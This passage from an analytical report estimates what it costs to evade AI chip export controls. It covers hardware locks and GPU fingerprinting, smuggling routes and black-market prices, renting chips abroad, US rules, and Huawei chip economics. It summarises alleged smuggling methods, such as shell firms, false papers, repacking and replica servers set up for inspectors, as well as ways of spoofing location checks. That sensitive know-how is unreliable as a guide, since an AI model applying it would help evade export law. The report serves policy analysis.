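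Ansari sees opposite weaknesses in the two new designs. Petrie's blocks are spread across the chip with no sealed boundary around them, while an enclosure is easier to harden but makes the guarantee processor a single point of failure. A manufacturer could use both, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible extra protections for his blocks.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

An attacker who only wants to move a chip to a forbidden country may not need to unlock it. If the chip's location check relies on a secret key, the attacker can extract the key, leave a cheap device at the approved site to answer the check with it, and ship the chip elsewhere.

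Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they update it depends on the chip and on a starting number, called a seed, and serves as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. The checking server would later send a seed it hadn't used before, so that a decoy couldn't replay an old answer.

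The test used 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

This could raise the cost per chip considerably, because the attacker would have to imitate the physical behaviour of each chip it moved, not just copy a key. But Tee and Happel haven't shown that such imitation is hard, and they say that showing it would take repeated rounds of attack and improvement. They also haven't tested whether fingerprints stay the same after transport or at different temperatures.

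Another difficulty is that one run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres over glass fibre. The manufacturer would also have to spend about 12 hours measuring each chip, because a daily check for five years needs about 1,800 unused seeds and the experiment recorded eight runs per seed. The recorded fingerprints would be worth stealing too. Anderson points out that if the SIM cards in the Gemalto hack had used physical fingerprints, the spies could have taken the file of fingerprints instead of the keys.

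### The range for an AI chip

The evidence supports only a rough range of costs. The table below assumes an attacker who unlocks 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each. The low figures apply if the attacker finds a class break for $1 million, a guess based on smartcards.

| Design | Low end, per chip | High end, per chip | What the high end assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware lock | $100 | $10,000 | The attack costs $100 million to develop |
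| Hardened enclosure, one chip in each | $100 | $30,000 plus labour | Half of all attempts destroy the chip |
| Thousands of blocks | $100 | Over $4 million | One alteration in 1,000 ruins the chip |

The low end is the same for all three because a stolen signing key or a shared software flaw would bypass the physical protection of any of them, so stronger hardware raises only the high end. Whether an attacker has to pay that much depends on how well the manufacturer writes its software and how well the licensing authority guards its keys.

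## What does it cost to smuggle chips?

Dealers in Shenzhen quote prices for smuggled AI chips, and prosecutors describe how the chips get there. Nobody advertises unlocked chips, so any estimate of what tampering costs is partly guesswork. The flagship product on the smuggling market in 2026 is a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. By Nvidia's specifications, each B300 does about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, so one server counts as 18 H100-equivalents. Every $18,000 that smuggling adds to the price of a server adds $1,000 per H100-equivalent.

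### From the order to a working server

Prosecutors describe much the same smuggling method in each case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists the common elements as companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

The smuggler first needs a buyer that can pass the seller's checks. Nvidia asks bulk buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their owners and executives are not Chinese nationals, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation. A new shell company would fail these checks. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company at the centre of the investigation, grew out of the overseas arm of a Chinese games firm.

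Smugglers can also get past the checks with help from inside the seller. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 B300 servers in August 2026 and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, cites the prosecutors' statement that an order of eight or more servers triggers a site inspection. The accused allegedly bought theirs in three batches, with help from managers at the Taiwanese branches of Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro, and with money from another company.

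False papers are the next cost. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer firm on charges of smuggling over $300 million of servers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes one order from the indictment, for 27 servers bought for about $7.6 million and shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The documents allegedly named permitted users and destinations. Such papers cost almost nothing to write, but anyone who signs them risks prison and will want to be paid for it.

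Shipping through a transit country adds freight and warehousing costs and takes longer. In the largest US case, from March 2026, prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two others with diverting servers to China. According to the indictment, as quoted by CFO Dive, the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes. Smugglers may also take the servers apart. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used thousands of chips from servers dismantled abroad. Nvidia called this far-fetched.

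Smugglers then have to hide that the servers have left. The March indictment describes thousands of non-working replicas in a Southeast Asian warehouse, with a team on site to set them up for inspectors. The allegations extend to a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). If a replica cost $5,000, it would add less than $300 per H100-equivalent to the cost of smuggling a B300 server.

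Most deliveries to mainland China seem to pass through Hong Kong. China charges 13% value-added tax on imported servers, which comes to about $4,000 per H100-equivalent if the importer declares the US price. Brokers also take a cut. One told Caijing he hoped to earn $5,000 per server, though he hadn't completed a sale after two months in Shenzhen.

Finally, the buyer has to install and maintain the server without the manufacturer's help, because Nvidia refuses service and support for diverted systems. Independent repair shops provide some of that help. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found shops in China that salvage parts from dead circuit boards and modify them by hand.

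Even very large systems have reached Chinese data centres. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes loan documents for Nvidia equipment at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed. One firm there offered collateral that included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that stands two metres tall and can weigh over 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle. Another firm listed a server from the same Blackwell generation when it borrowed from a leasing company owned by a local government agency.

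### The price of a B300 server

In November 2026 several outlets reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for B300 equipment, but they disagreed about what the price covered. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, said it was the price of a rack, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, referred to a "chip markup".

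The $2.8 million is almost certainly the price of one eight-chip server. In October a single server in Shenzhen cost at least 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million. By 3 December the price was $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which summarises South China Morning Post reporting. If $2.8 million had bought a rack of 72 chips, each chip would have cost about $39,000. A B300 server costs $69,000 per chip in the United States, so the smuggler would have been selling at a loss.

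The US price is also uncertain. Caijing reports about $550,000 per server, while the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports about $400,000 in *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million, or five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000. This range matters little because the black-market price is so high. At $2.8 million, the extra cost per H100-equivalent is $133,000 with the lowest US price and $118,000 with the highest.

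The next table uses $550,000, and converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

| Date in 2026 | Price of one server in China | Extra cost per H100-equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8–1.0 million | $15,000–27,000 | Caijing |
| June | Over $1.1 million | Over $31,000 | 快科技 |
| September | Over $2.2 million | Over $94,000 | Caijing |
| 10 October | At least $2.5 million | At least $110,000 | Caijing |
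| Early November | $2.8 million | $125,000 | Downing |
| Late November | Up to $3.4 million | Up to $158,000 | Ferreira |
| Early December | $3 million | $136,000 | 方 |

In April, then, smuggling added about $20,000 to the cost of a chip, the same as the next-best route in the invented example. By November it added $125,000, about six times as much. If smuggling at that price were the next-best route, the $100 million attack in the example would pay for itself after about 800 chips instead of 5,600.

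These are mostly asking prices, and an advertised server may not exist. The broker in Caijing's investigation had heard that there were 1,000 B300 servers in Shenzhen. He waited outside a hotel where the owners were supposedly staying and met 40 or 50 other brokers, but none of the owners.

The Shanghai loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million, is some independent evidence that the prices are real. If the rack was the only collateral and the loan didn't exceed its value, each of the rack's 72 chips was worth at least $194,000, nearly three times the US price of a B300.

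A buyer who can wait pays less. On 8 September a contract for delivery in four to eight weeks priced a server at 10.3 million yuan including tax, which is about $55,000 extra per H100-equivalent. Servers for immediate delivery cost over 15 million yuan that month. But a buyer who waits may not get the server, because the seller can back out if prices rise. Caijing gives the example of a seller who agrees to a price of 7 million yuan for a server that would sell for 13 million by the time it arrives. The seller can pay the buyer a 30% penalty, sell to someone else and still come out almost 4 million yuan ahead.

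The steps in the chain don't explain prices this high. Tax, replicas, a broker and a 12-week delay add perhaps $7,000 per H100-equivalent, not counting bribes, seizures and the risk of punishment. Most of the rest is probably a scarcity premium. A government with its own smuggling network could therefore get chips for much less than the market price, as long as it doesn't need more than the network can carry. A private smuggler who uses a server instead of selling it gives up the market price, so the server costs them nearly as much as it would cost any other buyer.

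### How many chips get through

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the shipments directly.

In customs declarations for the year from December 2024, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed reported $4.6 billion of imports from Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. People familiar with the trade told the Financial Times that much of this went on to China. In late 2024, US inspectors visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and found advanced chips still in their boxes.

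The court cases give amounts too, but these come from charges and not convictions:

| Case | Alleged scale | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| US, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers, bought in 2024–2025 | 67,000–90,000 H100-equivalents |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | 2,340 H100-equivalents |
| US, October 2026 | Over $300 million of servers, 2023–2024 | About 8,500 chips |

Fortune (2026) reports that the servers in the March case held both H200s and B200s, so the figure depends on the mix. The low figure assumes only H200 servers at $300,000 each, and the high figure assumes only B200 servers at $500,000 each. The figure for the October case assumes that the whole $300 million bought eight-chip servers at about $281,000 each, the price in the Kuala Lumpur order. The buyer in the October case was allegedly the Chinese government, according to an FBI official in the U.S.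 Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

By the same arithmetic, Megaspeed's declared imports come to 123,000 to 166,000 H100-equivalents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the Supermicro scheme also served Megaspeed and its customers, but the servers came from different manufacturers, so the amounts can be added. The total is 190,000 to 256,000 H100-equivalents over about two years, if everything reached China. The true figure for these two channels is probably lower, but it excludes smugglers who haven't been caught.

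There is less evidence on the total for 2026. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on an investigation that put sales to China in the billions of dollars. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" after B300s were found in the state-owned company's network. Nvidia sells so many chips that a small fraction of them could still be a great deal of compute for one attacker.

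### Could smugglers supply a large buyer?

An attacker who wants 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 556 B300 servers, more than four times the number in the Taiwan case. At $2.8 million each, the servers would cost $1.25 billion more in total than in the United States. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, the attacker would need about 5,600 servers and pay an extra $12.5 billion, even if an order that large didn't raise the price.

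It almost certainly would. A broker visiting three warehouses in Hong Kong counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100s and a dozen or more H200s. Larger orders are possible, since one supplier told Caijing that the better channels sell at least 128 servers at a time, but an attacker would need several such orders. By early December, Shenzhen resellers said B300 servers had run out and buyers were turning to H200s, H100s and even A100s, which date from 2020.

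Prices react strongly when supply falls. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. But demand was growing at the same time, and nobody has published the number of servers sold at each price, so we can't tell from this increase how much one more large order would raise prices.

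Smugglers have handled large orders before. According to Converge Digest, prosecutors in the March case allege that about $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be 1,000 to 1,700 servers, enough for an attacker who wants 10,000 H100-equivalents. Orders this large depend on a few companies that can pass the seller's checks, and any of them can suddenly lose its supply if it is exposed. Nvidia, for example, says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

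New supply can appear just as suddenly. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for resale after the US restricted remote access in November. If those chips reach China, the price could fall again.

### What the price leaves out

A buyer who orders a server ahead may bear the risk that officials seize it in transit. If one shipment in ten disappears and the buyer can't recover the money, the September contract would cost about $9,500 more per H100-equivalent. When a buyer pays for a server already in Shenzhen, the seller has taken that risk and included it in the price.

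Hardware failures are another hidden cost. Suppose 5% of servers fail beyond repair in their first year. A buyer with a warranty gets replacements, but one who paid $2.8 million per server on the black market loses an average of $140,000 for each server bought, or about $7,800 per H100-equivalent. Repair shops reduce this loss when they can salvage parts.

A buyer who accepts whatever chips are available may also get less useful compute than you would expect from their total in H100-equivalents. Training a large model spreads the work over many chips that constantly exchange results, so the faster chips often have to wait for the slower ones. Avoiding this in a cluster of B300s, H200s and A100s takes extra engineering, which the buyer would have to do without Nvidia's help.

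The price also doesn't include any penalty the buyer itself risks, and it is for a chip without a lock. If smuggled chips required operating licences, the buyer would also have to pay for tampering.

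## Can renting chips abroad replace owning them?

In November 2026, a Chinese company had to pay about five times the US price for a B300 server in Shenzhen. The company can also use an identical server in a Malaysian data centre over a network. This is called remote access, and US law mostly allowed it until that month.

### How a lease works

A data centre's operator usually owns the chips and pays for the building, power and cooling. The customer signs a contract for anything from a few hours on one chip to several years on a whole cluster. A Chinese developer can sign directly or through a foreign subsidiary. The developer's engineers then log in from Beijing and run their programs much as they would on their own machines.

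Moving the training data to the chips and the finished weights back isn't much of an obstacle. A language model's training set of 30 trillion tokens (word fragments), at about four bytes each, is 120 terabytes. That fits on a handful of large hard drives, or takes a little over a day to send through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A model with a trillion weights takes up only about two terabytes. But during training, both the data and the weights are on the operator's premises.

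Distance doesn't matter much either. A signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Singapore and back, a delay that someone waiting for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice.

Renting also gets around location verification without any tampering. The chip stays at its declared site and passes every check, wherever its user is. An operating licence could be a bigger obstacle, but only if the issuer asks who the operator's customers are or what they run.

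### Why export law allowed it

Export law developed to control things that cross borders. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network wasn't subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So an operator in Malaysia could let a Chinese company remotely use a chip that required a licence to ship to China.

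The law was stricter about owning chips than about renting them. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy a server, but not to rent the same server from a local data centre.

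BIS's January 2026 terms for shipping chips to China require the recipient to screen its customers so that forbidden parties can't use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

### What renting costs

In 2025 an H100 commonly rented for about $2 to $3 an hour, or roughly $17,500 to $26,300 for a year of constant use (8,760 hours). Large leases are private deals and chips have become scarcer since then, so a Chinese developer may well pay more now.

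For comparison, a legal owner who pays $550,000 for a B300 server spends about $30,600 per H100-equivalent. If power, space and staff cost another $1,500 a year per H100-equivalent, and the chip is worth nothing after three years, owning it for that time costs about $35,100, or $1.34 an hour. For a server bought on the black market for $2.8 million, the three-year cost is about $160,000 per H100-equivalent, or $6.10 an hour.

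| Hourly rent per H100-equivalent | Cost of one year | Cost of three years | Extra cost over legal ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $17,500 | $52,600 | $17,500 |
| $3 | $26,300 | $78,800 | $43,700 |
| $5 | $43,800 | $131,400 | $96,300 |
| $8 | $70,100 | $210,200 | $175,100 |

On these assumptions, smuggling a chip at November's price is cheaper than renting only if rent is above about $6 an hour. If the owner could resell the smuggled chip for a third of its price, that threshold would fall to about $4. Either way, someone who can rent at $3 has no financial reason to smuggle a locked chip into China, even if the lock costs nothing to break.

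The comparison is closer for an attacker who can buy governed chips at the ordinary price. In the invented example, the $100 million attack pays for itself after about 800 chips if smuggling is the next-best route. If the attacker can rent instead, the break-even point rises to about 2,400 chips at $3 an hour and about 6,500 at $2 an hour, so a weaker lock is enough when renting is cheap.

For a short job, renting is better still. Training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations takes about 7 million hours of H100 time if the chips run at 40% of full speed. At $3 an hour, that costs $21 million. Buying 1,000 H100-equivalents on the black market costs about $156 million before training starts, although the buyer can keep using the chips or sell them afterwards.

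### Who has been renting

Many Chinese developers train their models on capacity they rent outside China, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Of these models, Kimi K3 drew the most attention in Washington. Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, and it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

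Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Only the first would clearly have broken the law at the time. The accusation did not include how many chips Moonshot rented, so K3 is weak evidence of how much compute renting abroad can supply.

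A few days later, in August, BIS's enforcement arm began a review of how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. Officials are drawing up one list of countries with black markets that move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Stanciuc points out that the second list is unusual for an enforcement office because it covers a legal activity.

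Sometimes the company that owns the chips is itself Chinese-owned. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two such Nvidia customers. One is RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-centre company with a Chinese-controlled parent, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the findings. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic, and the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies applies only outside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some of the Chinese-owned US companies then leased or sold chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

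Nobody has published a total for how much capacity Chinese companies rent, and the best hint is a complaint from a Singapore operator. Sputnik (2026), citing the Financial Times in *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务*, reports that Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese companies. The Singapore group objected that it is hard to find enough other customers outside the United States. It had a commercial reason to complain, but the limit would hardly trouble operators if Chinese companies were a small part of their business.

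Chinese companies looked into renting more chips abroad when they expected the rules to tighten. In early November, a scandal broke over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Afterward, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in overseas capacity, other companies asked operators about reserving it, and smaller AI labs considered approaching big rental companies in Southeast Asia, according to three people familiar with the events cited in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). The US rule came out within days.

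### What the law says now

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", which means that BIS can still revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule regulates the chips themselves, because BIS's powers were built around goods. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is, even if a Chinese company uses a foreign subsidiary. According to Morrison Foerster, an owner that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even if it had nothing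 to do with the original export.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or at most 330 of the newer B300s.

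That is still a useful amount of compute. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would do 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in just under 13 months, enough to reach the EU's threshold for a model with high-impact capabilities. By then, though, the leading developers would have more advanced models.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of sites that share work over a network. A developer might therefore try to rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites. This could work well for answering users' questions or running many small experiments. Training a single large model is harder to split, and connecting the sites to do it could make them count as one.

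*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the curbs exempt recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This exception is large because these systems use a lot of compute. A developer might also disguise other work as a recommendation system, since the data centre operator may not be able to tell what a customer's programs are for.

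Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk "future export restrictions". BIS can therefore stop an operator from getting more chips, but the ones it already has will keep working. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, so an operator may also come under pressure from its own government. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge.

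Congress may give BIS clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency control remote access itself as well as the chips that make it possible. In August, Stanciuc reported that the House had passed a bill to grant this power but the Senate had not, and that Nvidia and other chip companies would certainly resist limits on overseas access. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

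On 3 November, two weeks before the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Stan, the demand covers only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

A percentage limit also doesn't cap the total. An operator with 10,000 chips could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, or 9,800 if it expanded to 20,000. Under the US rule, it would need a licence in both cases.

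### What a renter gives up

Someone who breaks the controls on a chip in their own country can keep using it until it fails or becomes obsolete, but a renter can lose access overnight if the operator, the host country's government or the United States decides to end it.

A single interruption usually does limited damage because developers save copies of a model during training. They lose only the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to find other chips. If the chance of losing access is 25% in any year and finding a replacement takes three months, the developer loses about 6% of its computing time on average, which is like paying 7% more rent. This estimate assumes that another operator is available. If a new rule makes many operators withdraw at once, the developer may not find a replacement it can afford.

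The operator can also monitor how customers use its chips. It knows who pays, how much power the chips draw and how much data goes in and out, and from these it can probably distinguish a long training run from a chatbot service. It may be able to see much more, because it has physical control of the machines. A customer can encrypt its data in transit and in storage, but the chip has to decrypt the data to process it. Nvidia's confidential computing system is supposed to hide the decrypted data from the operator, unless the operator mounts a sophisticated physical attack. A developer that rents chips must therefore trust the operator, and every government that can pressure the operator, with its model weights.

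Most companies accept that risk, as they do whenever they use a cloud service. A military or intelligence agency can't easily accept it. China's state secrets law forbids taking classified material out of the country without approval, and the size and timing of even an unclassified project could reveal a great deal.

A friendly operator would reduce the danger because it would be less likely to inform on a Chinese customer. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reports that the Chinese government partly owns one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia, which works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. But such an operator's data centres would still be in another country, whose government could search them or cut off their power.

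How well renting replaces an unlocked chip therefore depends on who wants the compute and what for:

| Attacker and use | Is renting a good substitute? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company training a commercial model | Yes, if it can get a large enough lease | It can accept some exposure to the operator |
| Company running a chatbot or small experiments | Yes | It can spread the work over many sites |
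| Private group doing something illegal | Only for small jobs | The operator may check its identity or report it |
| Developer evading a treaty limit on training | Only if the operator ignores the limit | The rented chips may have the same controls |
| Military or intelligence agency with secret work | Rarely | The data would have to leave its control |
| State preparing for a war or blockade | No | It could lose access when it needs the chips most |

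For the commercial developer, the November rule matters more than any of the technical drawbacks. If the developer can't get a large lease, or operators charge much more to cover the legal risk, its next-best route may again be smuggling, and a lock would then have to be harder to break.

A state has more options than the table shows, because it can divide its work between rented and owned chips. Suppose it has 50,000 H100-equivalents at home and companies are using 30,000 of them for commercial models. If those companies rent abroad instead, the state can use the 30,000 for secret military work without running any of it on foreign machines. This works only if the state can move the companies before the leases run out or the rules block foreign rentals.

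## What does computing cost on chips that China makes or may legally buy?

A Chinese buyer that can't or won't rent abroad can still get chips at home without smuggling them. Huawei and several smaller Chinese companies make AI chips that carry no US controls. Nvidia can also sell some of its chips in China, either because they are slow enough to need no licence or because the US government has granted one.

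### The cost of a useful calculation

A cheap chip can be an expensive way to compute if it is slow. To compare two chips, divide everything each one costs over its life by the useful arithmetic it does in that time:

cost per effective FLOP = (chip + server + network + power) / (peak speed × utilisation × time in use)

A FLOP is one calculation, and an effective FLOP is one that does useful work. The server cost is the chip's share of the cost of the machine around it, and the network cost is its share of the cost of the cables and switches between machines. The power cost also includes other running costs, such as space and staff.

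Peak speed is the number of calculations per second the chip can do in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches on a real job. It loses the rest while it waits for data from its memory or other chips, or because the software uses it inefficiently. Time in use is the chip's working life, minus repairs and idle periods.

### A Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip

Huawei designed its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, for training models and generating answers. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,300) per card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the chip is about half as fast as an H100, so it counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 2.25 for Nvidia's B300.

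The other costs are rougher. I assume $15,000 per 950DT for the server and network, and $5,000 to run it for three years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives 600 watts for a card with a closely related chip, so the total with cooling and the rest of the server may be about a kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would then make up about $1,900 of the running cost over 24,000 hours, a little over 90% of three years.

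At 30% utilisation, a 950DT would do about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> useful calculations in those 24,000 hours, for $57,000 in total. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would cost about $44 million.

A B300 and its share of the server cost $69,000 at the US price. The network adds $7,000 and running costs add $10,000, for a total of $86,000. The last column of the table shows how much more each option costs, per H100-equivalent of useful work, than legally bought B300s.

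| Chip | Cost over three years | Utilisation | Cost of 10<sup>25</sup> useful calculations | Extra cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, US price | $86,000 | 40% | $11 million | None |
| B300, black-market price in early November | $367,000 | 40% | $47 million | $125,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $57,000 | 40% | $33 million | $76,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $57,000 | 30% | $44 million | $114,000 |
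| Ascend 950DT | $57,000 | 20% | $66 million | $190,000 |

A 950DT is therefore a much worse buy than a B300 at the US price, but a Chinese company can't buy a B300 at that price. Computing on a 950DT is cheaper than on a smuggled B300 if the 950DT's utilisation is above about 28%. In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported 30% utilisation when training a large model on about 6,000 older Ascend chips. An outside developer with less help might do worse.

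The specifications are also uncertain. For the 950PR, which has the same computing circuits as the 950DT, Epoch AI gives a speed of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second at 4-bit precision, but Tom's Hardware gives only 1.56 × 10<sup>15</sup> for the card. If the 950DT were slower by the same proportion, every Ascend cost in the table would be 28% higher.

### Memory and software

The 950PR sells for a little over 80,000 yuan, or $12,000, less than a third of the 950DT's price. The two chips differ mainly in their memory, which the 950DT can read at 4 terabytes per second and the 950PR at only 1.6.

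How much this matters depends on the job. When a model reads a user's question, it processes all the words together and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. When the model writes its answer, it produces one word fragment at a time and has to fetch its weights again for each, so fast arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for data.

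The cost of memory speed is therefore a better basis for comparing chips used to write answers. Including servers and networks, each terabyte per second costs about $9,500 on a B300 at the US price, $13,000 on a 950DT and $45,000 on a smuggled B300. Epoch AI found that the 950DT and the B300 cost the same per terabyte per second, but it counted only the chips, at assumed prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively.

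Some evidence suggests that the 950DT serves models well. Tom's Hardware's *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax claims its model produces 1,589 word fragments per second per chip, as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300. But MiniMax compared different models, so its model may match the others because it does less arithmetic per word, not because the chip is as fast.

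Software can change such results severalfold. Epoch AI cites a test in which a GB300 rack produced 1,920 word fragments per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's chip software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, which developers have spent many years improving. The 950 series should be easier to program because Huawei added hardware support for the way CUDA divides up work.

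Training is harder on Huawei's chips because so many have to work together. To do 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in 100 days, a developer needs about 1,300 B300s at 40% utilisation, or 7,700 950DTs at 30%. Huawei plans to sell systems that link up to 8,192 chips. But chips at opposite ends of a system have to share connections, so software must keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

### What developers have run on Chinese chips

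In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

Serving finished models has gone better. TrendForce relays a report that Huawei was supplying 950PRs and 910Cs, its previous flagship chips, for DeepSeek's V4. According to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba were planning by March 2026 to order the 950PR after successful tests, partly because it worked better with software written for CUDA. ByteDance also buys from Huawei's smaller rivals. Reuters reports that one of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled the number of chips it plans to deliver to ByteDance this year to 100,000 and gave up some it had meant to use itself.

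Chinese chips are also becoming available to rent. Huawei planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service in China on 30 September and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). A separate 950DT cluster serves foreign customers from Shantou, on China's south coast, next to where undersea cables come ashore.

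DeepSeek is trying again to train models on Huawei chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in September that he aims to rely on them for training, DIGITIMES (2026) reports. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. At the price Huawei was quoting, the cards alone would cost about $6 billion. DeepSeek probably would not plan to spend that much if it still expected the problems it had with R2, though it may also doubt that it can get enough Nvidia chips.

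### How many chips Huawei can make

The 910C seems cheap for its performance. It costs about 110,000 yuan ($16,400) and, by Epoch AI's figures, is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s. If its server, network and running costs match the 950DT's, 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would cost $18 million at 30% utilisation. The extra cost over legally bought B300s is $23,000 per H100-equivalent, less than a fifth of what smuggling adds.

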